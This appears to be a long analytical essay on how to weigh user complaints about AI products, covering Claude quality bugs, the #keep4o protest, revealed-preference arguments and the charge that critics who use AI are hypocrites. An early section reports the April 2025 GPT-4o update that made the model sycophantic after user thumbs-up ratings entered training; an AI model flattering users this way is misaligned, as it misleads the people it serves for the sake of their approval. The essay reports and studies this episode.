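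InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises a later postmortem in which Anthropic listed three overlapping faults. One sent requests to the wrong servers, another corrupted some output, and a third came from an error in the software that prepares the models to run on Google's chips. The symptoms differed between platforms, which Anthropic said had "created a confusing mix of reports". The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that the company admitted it had taken too long to notice the problems.

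A small percentage of requests can mean a large percentage of users:

share of users affected at least once = 1 − (1 − share of requests affected)^(requests per user)

A fault that affects 1% of requests at random will reach about 30% of people who make 36 requests. In the worst hour of the 2025 episode, the routing fault affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) says that about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. The routing was also "sticky". A user whose message went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again, so some people got a series of bad answers while others got none.

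The three faults in 2025 were accidental and the lower default in 2026 was deliberate, but in both years users noticed a decline that Anthropic's tests had missed. After the first episode the company promised more sensitive tests and better tools for investigating users' reports, yet about six months later it was again slow to recognise a real decline. A sudden rise in complaints is therefore worth investigating even when the company's test results look normal.

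### Testers who thought GPT-4o was "slightly off"

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes how users soon complained that ChatGPT had become obsequious. OpenAI had received a warning before these complaints, and by Sunday 27 April it agreed that the model was not behaving acceptably. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

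A few days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained how the company had decided to release the update. Its automated tests of the model's behaviour had generally looked good. It had also run an A/B test, giving the update to a small number of users and comparing their ratings, preferences and use with those of other users. The users who received it seemed to like it. But some expert testers who had spent time talking to the model said that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway and later described this as "the wrong call". Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting the tests over these impressions.

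The A/B test consisted partly of opinions too, since a thumbs up is a very short self-report. It records that a user liked an answer, but not why, so thousands of them could not show OpenAI whether people liked the new model because it was more helpful or because it flattered them. Cheng and colleagues later found that people rate flattering replies more highly, so a sycophantic model should do well in an A/B test.

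The same kind of rating probably helped cause the problem. OpenAI trains its models partly by having them write responses, scoring these against several standards, and making high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the scoring. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the standard that had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI did not test specifically for sycophancy before release, so users' approval influenced the decision to launch as well as the training.

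The testers correctly sensed a problem but did not clearly identify it. OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Their warning is also easy to overrate in hindsight, because OpenAI has not said how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. A writer at Interconnects who sympathised with the company said that with a strange model "you can feel like you're psycho-symptomizing yourself", and that relying on such judgments feels risky.

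Suppose one update in ten has a serious flaw, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of flawed updates and 30% of sound ones. The likelihood ratio of their unease is 80/30, or about 2.7, which raises the chance of a flaw from 10% to 23%. That would justify spending a few days finding out what was bothering them, though not abandoning the update.

OpenAI has since said it will treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when it cannot measure them precisely and the A/B tests look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and give direct feedback.

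### What people said they lost with GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and many users protested on the social network X under the hashtag #keep4o. Within days the company brought GPT-4o back as an option for paying users. It retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. Protesters called the newer models "cold", "robotic" and "soulless".

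The August protest was about work as well as affection. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examines 1,482 English posts from nine days that month. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o, and about 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. One user did not care whether GPT-5 was smarter, because "a lot of smart people are assholes". Some people said the new model was less creative.

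In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 original posts from 6,270 accounts over a longer period, from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the 57,419 posts clear enough to classify, 22,879 gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes. A post could have up to two reasons.

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
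| Its style and the quality of its replies | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2% |
| No adequate replacement | 28.2% |
| Wider social or ethical values | 25.2% |
| Personal support and a shared working history | 11.4% |

In 46.3% of the 27,560 posts that made a specific demand, users wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility. Users asked for restored access to GPT-4o in 42.1% of these posts, and for compensation or a similar remedy in only 1.1%.

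The percentages are approximate. Wu classified the posts with GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model in dispute, and has so far checked this kind of automated coding against a human's only for the reasons people gave, in a sample of 200. The accounts averaged almost ten posts each, so a few very active people could have strongly influenced the results. The posts came from people who had joined a protest, so they are a poor guide to what most ChatGPT users thought.

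OpenAI has acknowledged part of what the protesters objected to. In September 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system might switch to another model during a sensitive or emotional conversation, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. A user who felt that GPT-4o had suddenly changed during such a conversation could have been right, because another model might have been answering. OpenAI had also presented lower "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" as an improvement in GPT-5. The company and the protesters therefore agreed that GPT-5 affected people's feelings differently, but disagreed about whether that was good.

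### A test of whether empathy was lost

Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested the claim that newer models had lost their empathy. A clinical psychologist wrote ten user messages for each of 14 emotional conversations. The users portrayed included a lonely retired person, someone having panic attacks and a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm. Three OpenAI models each went through every conversation five times, producing 2,100 replies in total, and an AI system scored each reply from 1 to 10 on six qualities.

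| Quality | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 | 0.115 |
| Detecting a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 | 0.001 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 | below 0.001 |

The p-value is the probability of differences at least this large if the models were the same. By the usual standard of 0.05, the difference in empathy could easily be chance, while the other two differences probably are not. GPT-5-mini was better at noticing that someone was in danger and worse at avoiding advice that should come from a professional. These two gaps were largest in certain conversations. When the 17-year-old began to talk about self-harm, GPT-4o's average score for detecting a crisis fell to 3.6, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. In the conversation about panic attacks, GPT-4o scored 9.68 for safe advice and GPT-5-mini scored 7.64.

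Keeman and Keeman conclude that users had mistaken a change in safety for a loss of empathy, but their data do not support so strong a conclusion. All three models had a median empathy score of 9 out of 10, which leaves little room to distinguish them. If the scoring system gives a 9 to any reply that names the user's feelings and offers support, a generic reply and a deeply personal one could both get a 9. Failing to find a statistically significant difference also does not prove that the models are equal. In the eight mental health conversations, the difference in empathy was statistically significant (p = 0.023), with GPT-4o slightly behind the others. This is evidence against the users' complaint that empathy had declined, but it also contradicts the claim that nothing changed.

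The conversations were unlike the ones people missed. The user's messages were the same whatever the model said, so a reply that would have made a real person open up could not change what the user said next. The conversations also lacked months of shared history, although trust and a continuing relationship were the most common reasons in Wu's study. The researchers also instructed every model to "be warm", which could have reduced the difference they were looking for.

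The study also did not test quite the right models. The protest began when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, but Keeman and Keeman tested GPT-5-mini, the smallest model in the GPT-5 family. They list the older model only as "GPT-4o", which had several versions. According to Wu, OpenAI never released a permanent, dated copy of the later version that people had used in ChatGPT. If the test used an earlier version, it did not include the model that the protesters wanted back.

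The scores came from EmpathyC, a product of the company that the first author founded. The paper discloses this, and the authors had no funding from OpenAI. But they did not check the scores against human judgments, even though the complaints that GPT-4o was warmer were human judgments. The significant results depend on this automated judge. They are also less certain than the p-values suggest, because five runs through the same script are not five independent conversations.

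Keeman and Keeman suggest that users remembered GPT-4o's best moments, since its empathy scores varied more than GPT-5-mini's. The scores of o4-mini varied even more, but users did not protest over it in the same way. They reply that few people used o4-mini for conversation. That may be true, but no users took part in the study, so it cannot show what users noticed or remembered. A better test would have people who say they miss GPT-4o talk to it and to GPT-5-mini without knowing which is which, then ask them to identify each model and say which they found warmer.

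### Why confirmed complaints do not give a rate of accuracy

In the Claude and GPT-4o update episodes, users were right that the product had got worse, and the companies' tests had missed it. Users were less reliable about the cause. They blamed the model when the fault was in the program around it, or blamed the hiding of its reasoning when the reasoning had already shrunk weeks earlier. It is less clear whether users were right in the protest over GPT-4o's removal, because the models did differ but nobody has adequately tested whether the newer ones were colder.

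Published postmortems don't show that users are usually right when they say an AI product has declined, because companies are much more likely to publish one when they find a fault than when they find nothing. Suppose there are 100 waves of complaints, and a real fault lies behind 20 of them. Companies find 15 of these faults and publish a postmortem for each, while the other 85 waves die down without any public explanation. Users were right in every case that has a postmortem, but in only 20% of all cases. The postmortems would look the same if real faults lay behind 80 of the waves and companies still found only 15.

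To estimate how often users are right, a company would have to investigate every wave of complaints, or a random sample of them, and publish the results even when it found nothing. It could also introduce small faults for consenting volunteers, then count how many noticed and how many complained when nothing had changed.

Even then, the rate would apply only to complaints about a product. David Wilson mentions a period of bad service before he left Claude for Codex. If he gave the dates, Anthropic could compare them with its list of faults. But Anthropic has no similar record of his attention, and Claude could have distracted him just as much when it was working perfectly.

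## The argument that paying users can stop

David Wilson does not need Anthropic's records to act on his complaint, because he can cancel his subscription. The commenter who said that nobody should use AI if it has negative effects was giving advice, and it may be good advice. Other listeners treat the same fact as evidence that the complaint is wrong. Their argument goes like this:

1. A person who judged that a tool did them more harm than good would stop paying for it.
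2. This person still pays.
3. So the tool does not do them more harm than good.

Economists call it revealed preference when they infer what people value from what they choose, and there are good reasons for it. A subscriber pays every month, which is better evidence of what they value than a blog post, where anyone can exaggerate for free. Users also know more about their own work and wishes than a stranger who thinks they should quit.

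As it stands, though, the argument supports only the conclusion that this person does not *judge* the tool to be harmful on balance. Step 3 follows only if that judgment is also right. Step 1 needs support too, because people do not always act on their judgments. The inference works when five conditions hold, and each can fail with an AI tool.

| Condition | How it might fail |
|---|---|
| The user knows about the harm | A pupil does not notice having learned less |
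| The user has enough self-control to act on that knowledge | Someone opens a chatbot for one question and stays two hours |
| The user has a real alternative | A developer can no longer do the work by hand |
| The choice is free | An employer requires the tool |
| The costs fall on the user | A colleague has to repair the careless code |

Users cannot weigh a harm they have not noticed, so the fact that they keep paying is no evidence against that harm. The other conditions can fail even when users see the harm clearly.

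### Harmful in some way, or harmful on balance

Even if all five conditions hold, the conclusion is only about the balance of good and harm. Suppose a developer spends 40 hours a month on useful work with a coding agent, and each hour is worth $5 to her. She also spends 20 hours a month tinkering with it, and each of those hours leaves her $4 worse off. The agent brings her $200 of benefit and $80 of harm, so she is right to pay $20 for it, and her report that it hurts her is still true. If she took the advice to stop, she would avoid the $80 of harm but lose the $200 of benefit.

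Most complaints like Wilson's are compatible with this. He calls the technology both amazing and horrific, which is consistent with paying for it. A listener who answers "then why do you still pay?" has refuted a claim Wilson may never have made.

Flat monthly fees make this situation more likely. Once the developer has paid the $20, another hour costs her nothing, so the price gives her no reason to stop when the useful work runs out. She decides whether to subscribe based on the whole month, so the subscription may be worth paying for even if she uses the agent too much.

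### People who limit their own use

People who always used a product exactly as much as they judged best would have no reason to restrict themselves. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, tested this with about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The app let a randomly chosen group set daily time limits, which in most cases they could not immediately override. They received no reward for setting any.

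Of the participants who could set limits, 78% chose ones strict enough to restrict their use and kept them to the final weeks of the experiment. Having the limits available cut average use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. People chose to give up those 22 minutes when they could decide a day ahead, although a believer in revealed preference would have taken their earlier use as evidence that they valued the time.

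The researchers also offered a random group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day. It was still 19 minutes lower in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that. People therefore seem to use these apps partly because they have used them recently. Allcott and colleagues put the two results into an economic model and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of use. That figure is less certain than the 16% because it depends on assumptions about how habits fade and how people respond to prices. The participants had also volunteered through social media advertisements, and the surveys had guided them through setting limits.

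The participants wanted to use social media less and cut their use by about a sixth, but few seem to have wanted to quit. The experiment is good evidence that people can use a product more than they want to, but much weaker evidence that the product leaves them worse off overall.

Researchers could easily run the same experiment with a chatbot, but the results might differ because someone fixing a bug usually has a task to finish and someone scrolling through videos doesn't. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* describes a chess study that comes closer. More than 200 students trained for three months with an AI tutor built for the experiment. All of them got automatic tips at important moments, and a randomly chosen group could also ask for more help at any time, including being shown the best move.

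That group improved by 30%, compared with 64% for the students who had only the automatic tips. The students who could ask for the best move did so sparingly at first, but by the end they were asking every three or four moves. In later interviews they said they had understood the downside. "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on," one explained. INSEAD Knowledge describes them as "fully aware" of their over-reliance.

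If their accounts are right, these students met the condition about knowledge but not the one about self-control. However, they were interviewed afterwards, when the downside of the extra help may have seemed more obvious than it had during a difficult game. The students with extra help still improved. The experiment shows that unlimited help was worse for them than rationed help, but it had no group without AI, so it can't show whether they would have been better off with no tutor.

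Wilson rationed himself by moving to a lower subscription tier, which was also cheaper. A company looking only at his payments could not tell whether he was trying to control his use or save money. Other users try to stop altogether and fail. Zhu and colleagues' collection of Reddit posts is direct evidence that some people find it hard to stop, since 153 of the posts were mainly about relapse, recovery or support.

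### Paying to keep an app and paying to abolish it

A person with perfect self-control may still use something they wish did not exist. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers asked more than 1,000 American college students how much money they would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The students knew that the researchers might later make some of them a real offer of a random amount, which would go through only if their earlier answers implied that they would accept it. Because the amount was random, exaggerating could not raise the offer and could only lose the student a deal they would have liked.

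The researchers then changed what would happen to everybody else. The table gives the average answers of current users.

| What happens for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| The student leaves and everyone else stays | Would need $55 | Would need $47 |
| The student leaves and other participants are asked to leave too | Would need $39 | Would need $37 |
| All participating students at the university leave together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

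People cite figures like the one in the first row to show that users benefit. That row compares having TikTok with being the only one without it. The last row compares having TikTok with nobody having it, and the average user would prefer that nobody had it. Adding the two figures gives the cost of being left out. For the average TikTok user, being without the app while others have it is $79 worse than being without it when nobody has it. For Instagram, the difference is $53.

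Users disagreed more than these averages suggest. Sixty percent of TikTok users would pay for everyone to leave, but only 46% of Instagram users would. When the researchers simply asked students whether they would prefer a world without the platform, only 33% of TikTok users said yes. Some may have wanted a month's break on campus but not to lose TikTok for good. All the participants were students, who may care more than older people about what their friends are posting.

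For comparison, the researchers asked about a maps app, and only 5% of students wanted a world without it. A chatbot used to plan a holiday is probably more like the maps app, because a neighbour having one doesn't make it worse to go without. AI is more like TikTok when people compete. If every other job applicant polishes their letter with a chatbot, the one who writes unaided may look worse than they would have before chatbots existed.

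### Parents who would buy AI and ban it

Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025), in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, looked for this kind of competition among 1,992 parents of teenagers. Parents said how much they would pay for a $60, three-month premium subscription to a leading AI model for their child's education. One in 100 parents would receive either the subscription or money, depending on their answer. Each parent answered for four situations, in which 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI.

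In the main experiment, with 993 American parents, the average amount rose by $1.83 for every ten percentage points of use by other teenagers. From 20% to 80% use, it rose by about $11, or more than 60%. In follow-up experiments, telling parents that more teenagers used AI did not significantly change their opinion of its quality or their support for a ban. This counts against the explanation that parents took other families' use as a sign that AI was good.

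The researchers also told some parents about the fall in test scores in the Turkish trial. These parents became much more pessimistic about AI's effect on quantitative skills. They were still willing to pay almost exactly as much as the other parents, but more of them would have preferred that no student be allowed to use AI (57% compared with 44%).

These parents' willingness to pay was poor evidence that they thought the product was good for children. They had learned about a harm and believed it, but would have bought the subscription anyway. One wrote that they didn't want their children to "fall behind their peers". A listener who saw only the purchase would have counted that parent as a satisfied customer.

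The experiment is not fully equivalent to the TikTok one. Its question about a ban involved no money, and it did not ask parents what they would pay to remove AI from every school. Parents were buying for a child, so any harm would mostly have fallen on the child. About half of the parents who started failed a question about how the payment worked and could not continue. In a second version that left out the benefits of AI, the warning reduced demand somewhat more.

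Students describe similar pressure. In *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025), a study of a liberal arts college, one student noted that others were using AI and said, "I felt like I would be at a disadvantage". But this pressure was not the main motive. Nearly a quarter of the coded answers were about saving time, which is an ordinary reason to like a tool.

### Developers who turned down $50 an hour

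METR's trials offer evidence that people want to keep AI at work. A growing share of developers did not want to join the second trial, which paid $50 an hour but ruled out AI for about half of their tasks. One developer from the first trial was "torn" between wanting to help and liking AI too much. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

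AI isn't necessarily worth more than $50 an hour to these developers. Suppose one of them has two tasks that would each take ten hours by hand, and the trial lets her use AI for one of them.

| How much faster she thinks AI makes her | Hours for both tasks outside the trial | Hours in the trial | Pay | Pay per extra hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as fast | 10 | 15 | $750 | $150 |
| Ten times as fast | 2 | 11 | $550 | $61 |

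If an experienced developer thinks AI makes her ten times as fast, the trial would pay her $61 for each extra hour of work, and she might reasonably refuse. If she thinks it only doubles her speed, she is turning down $150 for each extra hour, so she must strongly dislike working without AI or have some other objection to the trial. Either way, her refusal depends on how much she believes AI speeds her up, and the developers in the first trial were wrong about that.

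The cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour also makes the two trials hard to compare. At the old rate, the same developer would have earned $450 or $183 for each extra hour, and some of those who refused might have accepted. Based on interviews and surveys, METR thinks developers refused mainly because they had higher expectations of AI, but that the lower pay probably contributed.

In its 2026 survey of technical workers, METR asked about money more directly. The median participant said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence. The choice was hypothetical, and some people named sums above their entire estimated wage. METR had not collected salaries, so it used Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate them from each person's employer and location. The question also asked workers to value something that mostly benefits their employers. METR suggests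 that a better survey would give participants a real chance of losing access for a month, question employers too, and ask about other work tools for comparison. The 29% figure would be less remarkable if people would give up as much to keep their calendar.

### Telling value from dependence

Even a perfect measurement of what people would pay to keep AI would not show whether it had harmed them. The amount depends on how well they would manage without the tool now, and using it may have changed that. The table shows what a month of work is worth to each of three imaginary developers.

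| Developer | Before AI | Now, with AI | Now, without AI | Least she would accept to stop | Effect of AI since she began |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept her skills | $3,000 | $3,500 | $3,000 | $500 | $500 better |
| Lost some skills | $3,000 | $3,100 | $2,600 | $500 | $100 better |
| Lost skills and enjoys work less | $3,000 | $2,900 | $2,400 | $500 | $100 worse |

All three would turn down $400 to go without AI for a month, and rightly. But AI has left the third worse off than if she had never started using it. Her refusal makes sense in her present situation, which AI helped create.

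Some evidence suggests that AI use can lower the value in the "without AI" column. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 61% of the participants with an AI assistant said they mainly used it to get answers. They were less likely to persist with tasks than participants who had no AI or who used it to aid their understanding. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so part of that difference may come from the kind of person who asks for answers.

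*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten heavy users in South Korea who were asked to give up chatbots for four working days and keep a diary. The diaries contain signs of both value and dependence. One participant compared the experience to living without a dishwasher, which is inconvenient but hardly a sign of addiction. But a junior developer described himself as "a developer who can't even catch a bug". All ten said that using chatbots had impeded their skills, and several enjoyed feeling more ownership of their work during the break.

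The researchers recruited only people who used chatbots often and scored high enough on a dependency questionnaire, so the result of ten out of ten doesn't show how common this is among users in general. Four days is also too short to separate the two explanations, because anyone who loses a useful tool will be slow and irritated at first, whether or not they have lost a skill.

A longer break would be more informative. If the developer in the table's last row stopped for six months, her skills might return, and the price she would demand to stay away should fall. A developer who had only lost a good tool would have no skills to recover, and her price might even rise as the inconvenience built up. Researchers could also test people's unaided work before they first used AI and again a year later, with a randomly chosen group starting late for comparison. This would fill in the "before" column,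 which no question about money can do. They could offer users a way to lock themselves out of a tool as well, since someone who values every hour with it would have little use for one.

### When somebody else chooses the tool

The argument that users can stop applies poorly to people whose employers require them to use AI. The subscription shows what the employer thinks the tool is worth. The worker's only free choice may be whether to keep the job, which is a very crude measure of how the tool affects them. If a worker's job is worth $2,000 a month more to her than the next best one, she would not resign over a compulsory tool even if it caused stress she would pay $1,900 a month to avoid.

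People can also feel pressure to use AI tools without being explicitly ordered to. A participant in Oh and colleagues' study said that even his professor now told him to get paperwork over with by using a chatbot. Another had once thought of this as cheating but came to believe that "you're the only one losing out if you don't". Wilson met a similar expectation at his job interview. How far such pressure weakens the inference depends on what would happen to a person who refused, since mild disapproval is easier to bear than a bad performance review.

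Some people pay for AI without having decided to buy it. *Imposing AI* (2025) describes software companies that add AI features to products people already use and raise the subscription price. Customers may find it hard to leave if they cannot export their files in an open format or if the people they work with will not switch. Renewing such a subscription shows that a customer wants their documents, but it may not show whether they want the AI.

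### Leaving and complaining

"You can stop" also assumes that leaving is the only sincere response to a bad product. The economist Albert Hirschman, whose 1970 work Wu applies to AI services, distinguished between exit, when customers leave, and voice, when they complain in the hope of a change. Loyalty influences which they choose, because people who care about a product have more reason to try to improve it before giving up on it.

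Users can consistently complain about a tool and keep paying for it. People complained about Claude Code in March 2026 while they were still using it, and Anthropic later found three changes that had made it worse, so their continued use did not disprove their complaints. Anthropic would have learned less from a cancelled subscription, since people also cancel because they have finished a project or want to save money.

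Leaving an AI tool can be difficult for reasons unrelated to its monthly price. Wu points out that other models aren't a real alternative for long-term users who can't transfer their established ways of working. A person with a year of saved conversations and instructions in ChatGPT would have to rebuild them elsewhere. Other users can switch easily. Wilson moved from Claude to Codex without much trouble, but he still had the same problem because his complaint was about how AI coding affected him.

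The critic has a fair point about complaints, however. Complaining takes little effort, and a company may reasonably listen more closely to customers who might leave. If someone who could easily cancel says every month that a tool is ruining their life but never tries a week without it, a listener may begin to doubt the word "ruining". The doubt should be about how serious the harm is, and it should be smaller if the person has tried to cut down and failed.

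### What continued payment does establish

Defenders of AI tools have better evidence than one person's monthly bill. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked representative samples of American adults who use AI whether they would give up all AI tools for a month for a payment that varied between people from $1 to $500. The researchers used the share who said yes at each amount to estimate the compensation users would need, which averaged $124.50 in March 2026, up from $98 the previous July. Across 115 million users, that comes to about $172 billion a year, far more than the researchers estimate consumers spend on these tools.

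The median was much lower, about $11. Most of the average comes from a minority of users who value AI very highly, including the 12% who turned down even $500. Frequent use predicted a high price far better than a paid subscription did. Compared with otherwise similar people, regular users needed about $37 more at the median, and those with a paid subscription needed only about $3 more. Once a listener knows how often someone uses AI, payment is therefore a fairly weak sign of how much that person values it.

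These figures help show how large an unnoticed harm would have to be to outweigh the benefit to the user. People who name a price have presumably allowed for the harms they know about. A hidden harm equivalent to $12 a month would be enough to turn a typical user's small gain into a loss, but it would have to be more than 40 times as large for someone who would refuse $500. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that the question was hypothetical and that their estimate leaves out digital addiction, changes in expertise and effects on other people.

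For a subscriber who chooses freely, continued payment sets this limit:

harm the user notices ≤ benefit the user expects + cost of stopping − price − value of the best alternative

If a person keeps paying $20 a month for a tool from which they expect $60 of benefit, could stop at no cost, and would get $15 of benefit from a free alternative, the harm they notice is probably worth no more than $25 a month to them. If stopping would cost them $300 in lost work while they relearned old methods, the limit rises to $325, and a listener can infer very little from their payment. The limit also assumes that they have recently considered whether to keep the subscription. Many subscriptions renew automatically, so a person may pay for months without reconsidering.

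Payment is good evidence against harm when the harm would be quick and obvious, the user spends their own money, and they could easily stop. The evidence is stronger if they have gone a month without the tool and then chosen to return after thinking it over. The blogger Numeric Citizen meets most of these conditions. Nobody requires the blogger to build private apps or competes with the blogger, and a serious nuisance would soon become apparent. The decision to keep paying is strong evidence that the apps are worth more to the blogger than the money and any trouble the blogger has noticed. If the blogger had written that AI was worthless, the subscription would have been a good reason to disbelieve it.

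### The users who have already left

If the people who keep paying for a product are mostly those who benefit from it, their payments give a misleading picture of the product, because the people it harms tend to leave. Suppose 1,000 people subscribe to a chatbot and it harms 100 of them on balance. Over a year, 10% of the other 900 cancel for unrelated reasons, which leaves 810 of them.

| Harmed users who cancel | Share of remaining subscribers who are harmed | Share of former subscribers who were harmed |
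|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 | 2.4% | 47% |
| 20 of 100 | 9.0% | 18% |

In the first row, harmed users can recognise the problem and leave, so someone who still pays is unlikely to have been harmed, as the argument says. But anyone who surveyed the remaining subscribers would find that the chatbot harms about one in 40, when it harmed one in ten of the original users. In the second row, the survey would give nearly the original rate, but continued payment would be almost useless as evidence of whether any one person was harmed.

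A user's continued subscription is a reason to doubt their complaint only if harmed users generally leave. But if they do, the contentment of those who remain is weak evidence of how often the chatbot does harm. To find out whether harmed users leave, a company could contact a random sample of everyone who subscribed in a given month, including those who have since cancelled, and ask why they left or stayed.

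## The charge that critics who use AI are hypocrites

People with good reasons to keep an AI subscription may still be told that they shouldn't criticise AI if they use it. In 2026 published critics faced this charge too. A 2026 essay in The Philosophical Salon begins with its author's impression that AI's fiercest critics now use AI, clumsily, to write their critiques. The author names no such critic and concedes that the impression may be wrong. The essay cites a survey in which more than 80% of workers said they used AI tools their employer had not authorised, but this is weak evidence about critics.

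"You use it yourself" can mean that the critic's claim is false, that the critic doesn't believe it, or that the critic has no right to blame other people. A listener may be right about one of these and wrong about the others.

### Why using a tool does not make a complaint false

Textbooks use the name *tu quoque*, Latin for "you too", for the fallacy of rejecting a claim because the speaker's conduct is at odds with it. Aikin (2008), in *Tu Quoque Arguments and the Significance of Hypocrisy*, gives the example of a father who tells his son not to smoke because it is unhealthy and addictive. The son replies that his father smokes too. Smoking is equally unhealthy whether or not the father does it, so the reply gives no reason to think the advice is wrong. Similarly, whether Claude scattered David Wilson's attention depends on what happened to his attention, not on whether he uses Claude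 again.

Using AI is better evidence against the claim that AI is useless. If someone makes this claim but chooses to rely on AI every day, that reliance counts against it. The speaker's inconsistency adds no further evidence, though, because a stranger's daily reliance would count in the same way.

Many critics never claimed that AI was useless. *Rainy Day Thoughts on AI*, a blog post from August 2026, complains that one side of the debate won't admit AI is useful because it is unethical, while the other won't admit it is unethical because it is useful. A listener who answers an ethical objection with "but you use it" makes the second side's mistake of treating usefulness as a reply to an ethical objection, since the critic's use shows only that she finds the tool useful.

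The father's smoking even supports part of what he said, because he called smoking addictive and is apparently unable to stop. Aikin calls this kind of answer "tu quoque judo", because it turns the force of the accusation against the accuser. A user who says a chatbot is hard to put down, and keeps using it, can give the same answer.

Continued use is only weak evidence that a chatbot is hard to stop using, because people also keep using tools they could easily give up. Suppose 90% of the people who find a chatbot hard to stop using still use it, and 60% of the people who could easily stop also still use it. Continued use then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. A failed attempt to stop is much stronger evidence. If half of the first group and 5% of the second have tried to stop and failed, the ratio is 10.

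### When conduct bears on sincerity

Aikin thinks the son can still fairly object that a father who ignores his own advice may not believe it, and that advice the speaker doesn't believe carries no authority. This objection matters only to the extent that the listener relies on the speaker's word. Anyone can check what Wilson says about ChatGPT's follow-up questions without trusting him, but his sincerity matters a great deal when he reports the tightness he felt in his stomach at a job interview, because nobody can check that.

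According to Aikin, inconsistent conduct counts against sincerity only if it is habitual and recent and the circumstances are similar. A vegetarian who once gives in to barbecue ribs is weak-willed, but she may still believe that eating meat is wrong. An atheist who was an altar boy 30 years ago has changed his mind. A father can send a small child to bed at 7:30 and stay up himself, because adults need less sleep. A maths teacher who bans chatbots from practice sessions but uses one to write letters to parents is in much the same position, because her pupils are there to learn maths and she is not trying to learn letter-writing.

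Aikin adds that hypocrites present themselves as models of what they preach. Wilson does the opposite, since most of his post is a list of his own excesses.

Even when all the conditions hold, a campaigner's conduct is rarely enough to show that they are insincere. Suppose a listener thinks that 10% of people who campaign against AI don't believe what they say, and that 90% of the insincere campaigners regularly use AI in private, compared with 30% of the sincere ones. Because insincere campaigners are three times as likely to use AI, learning that a campaigner uses it raises the odds of insincerity from 1:9 to 3:9. The campaigner is still 75% likely to be sincere.

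Aikin argues that critics' conduct can matter even when they offer an argument instead of asking for trust. People who don't know the subject can mistake a bad argument for a good one, and an insincere or incompetent speaker is more likely to have picked only the convenient evidence. Readers who can't follow a technical case against AI may therefore reasonably be warier if its author doesn't act on it, though those who can follow it don't need to consider the author's conduct.

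Conduct can also suggest that advice is impractical. If a developer urges all her colleagues to give up AI but can't manage it herself, despite having the means and the desire, her failure is some evidence that she is asking too much. But it may show only that she can't do it alone. Aikin imagines a train robbery in which the passengers could overpower the robber if they all rushed him, but he would shoot anyone who tried it alone. A passenger who says "we should all rush him" and stays in his seat is not a hypocrite. Many of the parents who would have bought their child an AI subscription, even though they preferred that no student could use AI, were in a similar position.

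### Who may blame others for using AI

In *Hypocrisy and the Standing to Blame*, Fritz and Miller (2018) describe two students, Jeff and Kate, who both cheat on the entrance test for American law schools. When Jeff reproaches Kate for cheating, she asks who he is to blame her. She is denying that he has a right to blame her, which philosophers call standing, but not that she cheated or that he thinks cheating is wrong. Fritz and Miller argue that Jeff does lack standing.

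Fritz and Miller build on an account by R. Jay Wallace (2010), who pointed out that everyone has an interest in being protected from moral criticism. A hypocrite who criticises others but not himself for a fault they share treats their interest as less important than his own. Fritz and Miller agree that hypocrisy violates equality, but they think Wallace's explanation works only when the blamed person knows about the blame or feels its effects. Jeff would still be a hypocrite if he condemned Kate silently.

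On their own account, a hypocrite has broken a norm and is disposed to blame others but not himself for breaking it, with no good reason for the difference. Jeff would therefore stop being a hypocrite if he blamed himself as well. A past lapse alone does not make someone a hypocrite. Someone who once made rude remarks and has forgotten them can criticise rudeness without hypocrisy, provided she would blame herself if she remembered.

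Macalester Bell had objected in 2013 that none of this removes a person's standing. People can be petty, mean or arrogant in the way they blame, and nobody concludes that they have lost the right to do it. Hypocrisy may be just another fault of this kind. Fritz and Miller reply that hypocrisy differs because of where the right to blame comes from:

1. People have a right to blame one another because they are moral equals.
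2. A hypocrite makes an unjustified exception of himself, and so implicitly rejects that equality.
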